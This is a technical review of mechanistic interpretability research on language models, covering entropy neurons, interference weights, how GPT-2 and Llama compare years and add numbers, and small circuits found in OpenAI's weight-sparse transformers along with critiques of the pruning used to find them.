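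Researchers call these entropy neurons because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the divisor in the final normalisation and the entropy both rose sharply, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer wrote in almost the opposite direction and had the opposite effect on average. But activating the original neuron more strongly sometimes lowered the entropy, so the researchers suspected the full mechanism was more complicated.

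### Why direct logit attribution misses entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons with large weights and a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\operatorname{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right),$$

where $u_t$ is the unembedding column for token $t$. A low value means that the neuron pushes all the logits by nearly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Direct logit attribution would give such a neuron a score near zero for any pair of tokens. It treats the divisor in the final normalisation as a constant, and an entropy neuron works by changing that divisor.

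To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the divisor fixed, so most of their effect passed through the normalisation.

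They also found that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely into about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The unembedding matrix maps these dimensions to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons of this kind in several other models, the largest being Llama 2 7B.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the explanation by removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium. They gradually replaced each changing divisor with a constant and continued training so that the model could adapt. Replacing the activation of any of the top three entropy neurons with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the new one. In a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation, the effect was smaller than in the original, so the training explains only part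 of the change. The model without normalisation was also overconfident, although the researchers think that losing its entropy neurons was only one of the reasons.

Baroni and colleagues found that a fixed divisor causes errors for attention heads too. In GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution differed from a head's actual direct effect by an average of 49% of the typical effect size. Without normalisation, the two matched exactly.

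### Induction heads and entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues then connected an entropy neuron to specific heads. They repeated a passage of 100 tokens of ordinary text, which gives induction heads an exact copy to continue. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident and four of its six entropy neurons change their activations substantially.

The most important was neuron 2378 in the last layer (labeled 11.2378, counting layers from 0). When the researchers stopped its activation from rising above its first-copy average during the second copy, the model's entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. On ordinary text, its activity slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model gave a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy",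 which was incorrect, and the neuron reduced the loss.

To find out whether induction heads activate the neuron, the researchers forced selected heads to attend only to the first token (BOS). Heads already do this when they are inactive, so it should disturb later parts of the model less than setting a head's output to zero. The researchers compared the three heads that scored highest for induction with six others in the same layers that usually attended to BOS but did little induction.

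Switching off one induction head, L5H1, significantly lowered the neuron's activation. Switching off either of the other two, L5H5 or L6H9, made little difference, but switching off all three lowered the activation further than switching off L5H1 alone, almost to its level in the first copy. This is stronger evidence than a dot product between a head and a neuron, because the researchers changed the heads and measured the neuron's response.

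The heads are in layers 5 and 6 and the neuron is in layer 11, so the signal could pass through many other parts of the model between them. Stolfo and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the induction heads produce a general signal that the text is repeating, and that entropy neurons respond to it. A full circuit would include the parts that carry this signal.

### Entropy neurons in larger models

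If entropy neurons restrain induction, removing them might make a model more likely to copy false statements. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy" from the context, answer "France" from its training, or give some other answer. They replaced the activation of each entropy neuron in the last layer with its average. The table shows how many answers changed to the one in the context, with the average for random sets of neurons in brackets.

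| Model | Had answered from training | Had given another answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

In four of the models, copying increased mainly on prompts where the model had given neither expected answer. Replacing the neurons rarely made a model switch from a correct answer to the one in the context, except in Mistral 7B. Overall, it changed at most 1% of a model's choices among the three kinds of answer. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but these results suggest the effect is small.

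The mechanism should also have only a small effect here, because the researchers always took the model's most likely token, and multiplying every logit by the same factor cannot change which token that is. The changed answers must come from the neurons' weaker effects on individual logits. The entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B had relatively small weights, so large weights are not a reliable sign of this kind of neuron.

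Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that the two versions share most of their entropy neurons, with very similar weights. This comparison used only weights, so the neurons could still activate differently in the two versions.

### Strong connections that are never used

The score $h$ depends only on a model's weights, so one can compute it for every pair of parts without running the model on any text. But two parts can have a strong connection and never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect.

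Superposition makes such connections likely, because a part that writes along one direction also slightly affects every part that reads an overlapping one. Researchers at Anthropic call these connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes them as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole. Anthropic had studied circuits one prompt at a time mainly to avoid these weights.

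In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified specific interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced its neurons with learned features from a transcoder and calculated every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each a product of the model's original weight matrices.

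They measured two properties of these weights. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $\omega$ from a part with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, the effectiveness is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\omega^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

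where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight has no effect when its source is inactive ($s=0$). It also has little effect when the rest of the model has made the token very unlikely. At a probability of 0.5, the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.25, but at 0.001 it is about 250 times smaller.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other contributions make "utions" very unlikely, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "E" second, after "T", a more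 common continuation. This example involves only tokens and logits, so transcoder errors cannot explain it.

In other cases, a weight's size was a good guide to whether it was helpful. A feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. Across the model, though, both helpful and harmful weights came in all sizes. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective ones were mixed.

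Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights by size did much more damage. Even so, almost half of a random sample of weights had a positive average helpfulness, which would mean more than 100 million helpful weights in a very small model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that would still leave about 8 million connections to explain. They suspect that a better choice of units would reduce this number more than a better way of ranking the weights would.

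The study suggests that scores based only on weights can link heads and neurons that are not active together. Neo and colleagues calculated their scores from a head's actual output on prompts that activated the neuron, so both parts were active. Wang's map of every possible connection in GPT-2 Small used only the weights, as does the search for attention-deactivation neurons. Anthropic's researchers had also seen the problem in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many of the virtual weights joined learned features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

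*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorted the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B into the roles that Gurnee and colleagues had proposed. It found two entropy neurons and just over 20 attention-deactivation neurons. Most of the attention-deactivation neurons also had broad direct effects on the logits, raising those of one large group of tokens and lowering the rest. So a neuron whose weights would let it quiet a head may affect the next token mainly in some other way. Researchers could check this by repeating the test that Gurnee and colleagues ran on the neuron in layer 4, removing the neuron's input to the head on ordinary text and seeing whether the head's output grows.

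## Comparing years and adding numbers

To add 18 and 24, a model has to bring both numbers to the position where it predicts the answer and then combine them. Attention heads can bring the numbers together, but neurons do most of the combining, because a head with a fixed attention pattern computes only a linear function of its input. One of the earliest detailed accounts of how heads and neurons split these steps is from 2023 and covers comparing years, an easier task than addition.

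### Predicting a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. With $s$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the token $y$, they measured

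$$\sum_{y>s} p_y-\sum_{y\le s} p_y.$$

GPT-2 averaged 81.7%. If it put all its probability on two-digit numbers, this average would mean about 91% on later years and 9% on the rest.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers patched paths with values from prompts whose start year ended in 01. A part that normally raises the probability of years after the start year then raises the probability of all years after 01, including years too early for the original prompt.

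The MLP blocks in the last four layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) and one head in layer 9 had the largest direct effects on the logits. The "32" can reach these MLP blocks only through heads. The researchers found seven heads, in layers 5 to 9, that attend from the last position to the start year's final two digits.

These heads raise the token for the start year most. After "1732", that token is "32", which is a wrong answer. The MLP blocks turn this boost to the start year into a preference for later years. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers patched only some of a block's paths.

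| MLP block | Direct path to the logits | Paths through later MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

The block in layer 8 affects the next token mainly through later blocks. The blocks in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after the start year, and the block in layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of those years.

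When the researchers replaced the values of everything outside the circuit with those from the 01 prompts, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they patched only the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning that GPT-2 gave more probability to years that were too early than to valid ones.

### Why one neuron cannot compare two years

Hanna and colleagues also patched each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10. Most had almost no effect, and none could do the comparison alone. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit of year $y$ is

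$$a_i(s)\,(u_y\cdot w_i),$$

where $a_i(s)$ is its activation for start year $s$ and $w_i$ is its write vector. The start year changes only the activation, so the neuron can push the same pattern of end years harder, more gently or in reverse. The correct pattern has to change shape, because "40" is a good answer after 1732 and a bad one after 1750.

Several neurons together can favour end years later than the start year. Suppose one neuron switches on for start years of 20 or later and raises the score of every end year after 20, and two others do the same at 40 and 60. For a start year of 45, the first two are on. End years after 40 get two increments, years from 21 to 40 get one, and earlier years get none. More neurons with other cut-offs would move the step closer to 45.

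The real neurons were less regular. One of the top ten always raised the scores of later years, and another lowered the scores of all years when the start year was near the end of the century. The sum of the top ten gave a rough version of greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovered 88.9% of GPT-2's performance on sentences about a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". But GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it leads to the wrong answer, such as predicting later years after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". After "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, GPT-2 relies on other components and repeats "32". Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

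### Addition with partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about arithmetic in larger models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They gave prompts such as "226-68=" to Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

In Llama 3 8B, six heads were enough for addition. Three of them are also used for subtraction, multiplication and division. Of these three, one copies the first number to the last position, one copies the second number, and one copies the operator. Blocking earlier heads from moving anything into the positions these three read made no difference, so each head carries information only about the token it reads. Neurons in the first layer have already added to that information, for example by marking a number as greater than 100 or as ending in 8.

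The answer becomes readable at the last position from layer 16 onwards. In each of the last 16 layers, the model needed only about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) for a given operation, with the rest held at their averages. Many of these 3,200 neurons follow a simple rule, such as being active when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder on division or contains a certain digit. For example, one neuron in the last layer is active for sums between about 240 and 270, and the ten numbers it raises most are 250 to 259.

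Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. They counted a match if the prompts that fitted the rule overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts where the neuron was strongest, so some of these neurons follow their rules only loosely.

Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy generally fell less on prompts that did not fit it. Removing neurons from several rules that fitted the same prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't fit, so the numbers in a prompt are enough to predict which neurons will matter.

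Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. The researchers had instead expected the model to fail on prompts that few rules covered.

### How the rules overlap on 42

As a simplified version of 18 + 24, suppose there are four rules, and each adds 2 to the logit of every number that fits it.

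| Rule | 41 | 42 | 44 | 52 | 142 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 42 or 142 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Even | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ends in 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Below 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **8** | **6** | **6** | **6** |

Each rule also fits other numbers, but only 42 fits all four, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as any other number. It would still be the most likely without the "even" rule, since all numbers that end in 2 are even.

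Arora and colleagues found a similar overlap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They applied their neuron-tracing method to 10,000 sums and sorted the neurons into 256 clusters. In the circuit for 18 + 24, one cluster is active mainly for sums near 40 or 140, and another for even sums. Switching off the even-sum cluster raised the probabilities of the wrong answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%. Switching off any other cluster left both below 0.5%. Switching off or doubling a single cluster never changed the top answer.

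The clusters' automatic labels can mislead. Despite its name, the cluster labelled "first operand echo" made the model less likely to repeat the first operand, 18. Switching the cluster off raised the probability of 18 to 24.4%, and doubling it lowered that probability to 0.3%.

### Months and hours as ordinary sums

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converting 14 to February. Language models represent the months on a circle, so a model could in principle also answer by moving six steps around it.

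Researchers searched the residual stream for small sets of directions that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could swap either input separately. After that block, swapping an input no longer worked reliably, but they could swap the answer.

The researchers then patched these directions from a months question into an ordinary addition prompt. With "six months after August" as the source, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across all prompts, it gave the predicted number (or that number plus 100) more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers, so at this stage the model still represented the two sums differently. Patching also worked in the other direction, with the sum from "6+8=" making the model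 answer "February" to a months question.

This explains a pattern in the model's errors. It answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those where the sum wrapped past December. Even on questions it got wrong, patching revealed the correct sum 63% of the time.

Most of the adding in layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer. Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Together, the neurons with period $T$ represent a sum $n$ roughly as a point on a circle:

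$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\;\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

Sums that differ by $T$ share the same point. If the sum is 14, the period-5 neurons narrow it down to 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 and so on. The period-2 neurons rule out the odd numbers, and the period-20 neurons separate 14 from 4 and 24.

These are gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream. About 17 of the 28 use this multiplication to combine the inputs in the months, weekdays and hours tasks. In one of them, one reading acts as a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The product is large when both conditions hold, and the sum then also leaves a remainder of 1.

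The next table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set these 28 neurons to zero, and when they instead set all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, the amount added is at most one full cycle.

| Task | Full model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Without the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
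| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

All the other layers were intact, so the 28 neurons are the core of one step, not a complete circuit for addition. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. Weekday sums came out four too high when patched into addition prompts, and the researchers don't know how the model numbers the days.

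The periods probably come from people writing numbers in base 10. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on addition in different bases. The researchers could perfectly read off remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the base-10 model, and by 3, 5 and 15 from the base-15 model. With a base-16 model, they did no better than chance. They suggest this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor.

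### Rules or an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues argue that models do arithmetic without a single algorithm, whereas Feucht and colleagues describe a procedure with an intermediate sum. Much of this difference comes from describing the model at different levels. A neuron that is active for even sums follows one of Nikankin's remainder rules and is also one of Feucht's period-2 neurons. Feucht and colleagues add an explanation of how such neurons combine to represent any sum.

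The two groups also focused on different parts of the model. Layer 18 produces a sum for later layers to use, while several of Nikankin's examples are neurons in the last few layers that directly make the answer's token more likely.

They still differ on how general the mechanism is. The same neurons work on questions about months, which we would not expect if the model had memorised its rules for prompts with a plus sign. This reuse suggests something more general than a loose collection of rules. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) cites it as a precedent for its own shared circuit, which tracks how much of a text remains to be written. But the model often fails to convert a correct sum into the right month, so the generality has limits. A useful next experiment would be to run Nikankin's classification on Feucht's 28 neurons.

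### Changes with training and size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Models with more than 160 million parameters all learned greater-than, one of the four tasks studied, at about the same rate. The ability appeared just after induction heads, which most models developed soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which make "12" more likely after "11", appeared around the same time. These heads later weakened in some models, but performance on greater-than did not drop.

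On the indirect-object task, different heads performed the same functions at different points in training, while the overall steps stayed the same. The evidence for this pattern is weaker on the greater-than task, because Tigges and colleagues tracked the heads but not the neurons that do the comparing. Larger models had larger circuits, and a circuit's size could change considerably during training.

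Nikankin and colleagues tracked neurons during the training of Pythia 6.9B. The rules in the final model appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that already followed their final rules accounted for an average of 79% of the rule-following neurons' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint. But the earliest checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, so the model may have used another method before then. Even the final model got only 30% of additions right, and the ablations covered only prompts it had answered correctly. The evidence across model sizes is stronger, because Llama 3 70B answers 97% of additions correctly and depends on the same kinds of neurons as the 8B model.

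## Closing quotes and counting brackets in a model trained to be sparse

The arithmetic circuits involve up to thousands of neurons, many of which follow their rules only loosely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training models to be easier to understand. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For some simple tasks, the resulting circuits were small enough to draw in full.

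### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 dimensions in the residual stream. They were trained on Python code written by other language models. After each training update, the researchers kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a part of the model reads or writes.

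Each neuron has so few nonzero weights that it can read only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels. It also sets individual channels apart from other directions in the stream, unlike in an ordinary (dense) model, because rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

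The nodes in these circuits are smaller than whole heads. A node is a neuron, a channel that a part of the model reads or writes, or one coordinate of a head's query, key or value. An edge is a single nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

### Twenty tasks and a learned mask

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True".

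To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node $i$ a number $\tau_i$ that decides whether the node stays. If $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar x_i$ is its average over the training text, the pruned model uses

$$H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \big(1-H(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar x_i,$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. They then trained these numbers, leaving the model's weights alone, to make both the task loss and the number of remaining nodes small. $H$ is flat on either side of its jump and so has no useful gradient, and they used the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

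Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient for the tasks (faithfulness) and necessary for them (completeness). The circuits passed both tests and were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

### Closing a quote

A Python string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In this task the opening mark and the bracket before it form one token, `("` or `('`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

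The token embedding puts double quotes in one channel and single quotes in another, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels. Neuron 985 detects quotes, with a positive activation on both `("` and `('`. Neuron 460 classifies the quote as double or single, with a positive activation on `("` and a negative one on `('`. Each neuron writes its result to a separate channel.

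Ten layers later, head 82 gets one coordinate of its key from the detector and one coordinate of its value from the classifier. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the position with the largest key, which is the opening quote. It copies the classifier's value from there to the last position. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single quote more likely.

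This layout fits the published totals. The nine edges are four into the two neurons, two out of them, two into the head and one out of it. The nodes are the two channels that the neurons read, the two neurons, the two channels they write, the head's reads of those two channels, its query, key and value, and the channel it writes.

Both neurons respond to quotation marks, but neuron 460 supplies the information the head moves, while neuron 985 affects only where the head attends. An attribution method that freezes attention patterns would therefore give neuron 985 a score of zero in this circuit, even though pruning kept it.

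The researchers checked that the query is a constant by fixing it on all of the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to the two neurons and the head's coordinates, so these nodes could also do other things. On the full range of training text, only some of the nodes responded exclusively to the concept they represent in this task.

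### Counting brackets by averaging

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list such as `[1, 2` with one bracket and a nested list such as `[[1, 2` with two. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges.

The embedding of an open bracket writes to three channels. Head 125 in layer 2 adds these up in one coordinate of its value, which acts as an open-bracket detector. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are nearly constant, so it attends about equally to every token so far. It therefore averages the detector over the context and writes the result to channel 1249, which the researchers interpret as the depth of the list.

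Head 80 in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no decision. The heads in this model have a learned extra option in the softmax, called an attention sink, that can take up attention. If the sink's weight is $e^s$ and the weights of all the text tokens add up to $e^z$, the share of attention that goes to the text is

$$\frac{e^z}{e^z+e^s}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s-z}}.$$

The head's query depends on the depth, so a greater depth raises $z$. When $z$ is 3 below $s$, the text gets about 5% of the attention. When $z$ is 3 above $s$, the text gets about 95%, and the head writes a large positive value to channel 1079, which makes two closing brackets more likely.

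In the year-comparison circuit, neurons did the comparing. Head 80 can make its comparison without neurons because the depth changes its attention pattern, so the simplified circuit contains none.

The full circuit also includes heads in layer 3 that amplify the depth signal and 48 neurons in the last layer that help produce the final logits. Gao and colleagues removed these parts and scaled up two of the remaining signals to compensate. This could hide something else that the removed parts do, so the researchers also tested replacing layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 with a linear function of layer 2's. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. Layer 3 therefore seems to add little to the channel that layer 2 doesn't already provide.

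### Why long lists dilute the count

If $k$ of the $n$ tokens so far are open brackets and the detector is 1 on each of them, the average is $k/n$, which depends on the length of the context as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the second head predicts two closing brackets whenever the average is above 0.07.

| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
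| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray open bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` (wrong) |

The researchers found both kinds of error in the sparse model. A stray bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. When a nested list was very long, the full, unpruned model closed it with only one bracket, and these errors correlated with the size of the signal in channel 1249. These results are better evidence for the circuit than its score on the original task, because the circuit predicted mistakes on prompts that weren't used to find it.

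Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as we would expect if they too count brackets by averaging. But the researchers did not trace the dense models' circuits, and other ways of counting could also fail on long lists.

### How heads and neurons can share the counting

Dilution is a general problem for softmax attention because a head that attends evenly measures proportions rather than totals. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that a transformer gives the sequences "10" and "1100" the same representation if it has no position information and lets tokens attend to later ones.

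A model can still count with proportions if it compares two of them. In a construction from *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), a head computes $C/(i+1)$, where $C$ is the number of matching tokens among the first $i$ and the extra 1 counts the BOS token, and MLP blocks do the remaining operations. To check for at least two open brackets, a neuron could compare $C/(i+1)$ with twice the BOS token's share, $2/(i+1)$, so that the length cancels out. The sparse model instead compares the average with a fixed threshold, so its result depends on the length.

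The BOS token also affects how many neurons a small model needs. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied one-layer models that output how often each token appears in a sequence. For example, A B D D B B gives 1 3 2 2 3 3. With a BOS token, the attention head can compare the tokens. Suppose each token attends equally to BOS and to every copy of itself. If there are $c$ copies, BOS gets $1/(c+1)$ of the attention, and a single neuron is enough to compute the count from this.

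Without a BOS token, anything all the tokens share averages to the same value whatever the count. The head can then only mix the tokens, and the MLP block needs one neuron for each symbol. Consistent with this, softmax models trained without BOS on an alphabet of 32 symbols came close to perfect accuracy only when they had at least about 32 neurons and 32 embedding dimensions.

Large counts remain difficult either way because their shares are close together. The shares for counts of 2 and 3 are 0.33 and 0.25, but those for 40 and 41 differ by only 0.0006. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a similar solution in which attention produces roughly $1/c$ for a count of $c$, which later layers have to invert.

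Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, worked out how large a model's parameters must be to make up for this. For a single attention layer followed by a linear readout that must give the exact count after rounding, the largest parameter vector must grow in proportion to $L$, the maximum text length in tokens. If a normalisation step with a learned scale follows the attention, it needs to grow only as $L^{3/4}$. This surprised the researchers, because normalisation discards the vector's length, which had carried the count. Normalisation turns the count into an angle along an arc, where the steps between counts stay nearly even for longer than on the original line. Some larger language models also represent counts along curves. Telling one open bracket from two is much easier than counting exactly up to $L$, so we can infer little from these rates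 about how large the sparse model's weights would have to be.

GPT-2 small also shows some evidence of counting. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of individual heads, looked for simple rules that explain the learned features, and found a few counting rules. One feature of a head in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times. They illustrated this with example texts and did not intervene on the feature, so the evidence is weaker than for the bracket counter. They also cite a 2021 construction in which a head subtracts the number of closed parentheses from the number of open ones, whereas the sparse model's circuit counts only the open brackets.

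### A partial explanation of a harder task

Gao and colleagues closely examined one more circuit but could only partly explain it. In this task, the code sets a variable called `current` to either an empty set or an empty string. Later, the model has to choose between `.add`, which works on sets, and `+=`, which works on strings.

The model seems to use two heads. The first, in layer 4, copies the name `current` to the token where the code sets the variable's value. The second, in layer 6, matches the later use of `current` with that copied name and retrieves the variable's type. The two heads are linked by K-composition, as in induction.

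Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the researchers had chosen these tasks because they looked simple. In harder tasks, the model still spread some concepts over several nodes that also did other things.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own mechanism

The main challenge to these results comes from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026). Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But pruning could also find a circuit for a task the model had never learned. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the right answer more than 95% of the time, while the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

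Some of the circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the pronoun task, one of the model's heads attends strongly to the name. Pruning removed this head's queries and keys, so it attended evenly to everything. The head still moved the right information because pruning kept only value coordinates that are active on names, but the circuit left out how the full model finds the name.

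Drori then pruned the model for a task with two people of different genders, where it has to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first person. A circuit can solve this by finding the first person's gender, or by finding the second person's and choosing the opposite. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits got almost all of these same-gender prompts wrong.

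Normalisation is part of the problem. Pruning shortens the final vector, so the last normalisation step magnifies whatever remains, and a few small contributions can then determine the answer. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values led to much larger circuits.

Drori replaced removed activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. The criticism applies to pruning and doesn't show that sparse training fails to simplify a model. A small circuit with a low task loss is now weak evidence by itself, but the evidence for OpenAI's bracket counter is stronger because it also predicted errors that the unpruned model went on to make.

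### Explaining more of a sparse model

Circuits cover only the tasks that researchers choose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead examined when individual nonzero weights in the MLP blocks matter. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising such tokens. A good rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss. The tokens it excluded could account for at most 25%, and the rule could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

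Rules that held up reliably on new text covered 15% of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of Drori's model and 0.4% in the smallest Pythia model. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, but most of the surviving weights still have no short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

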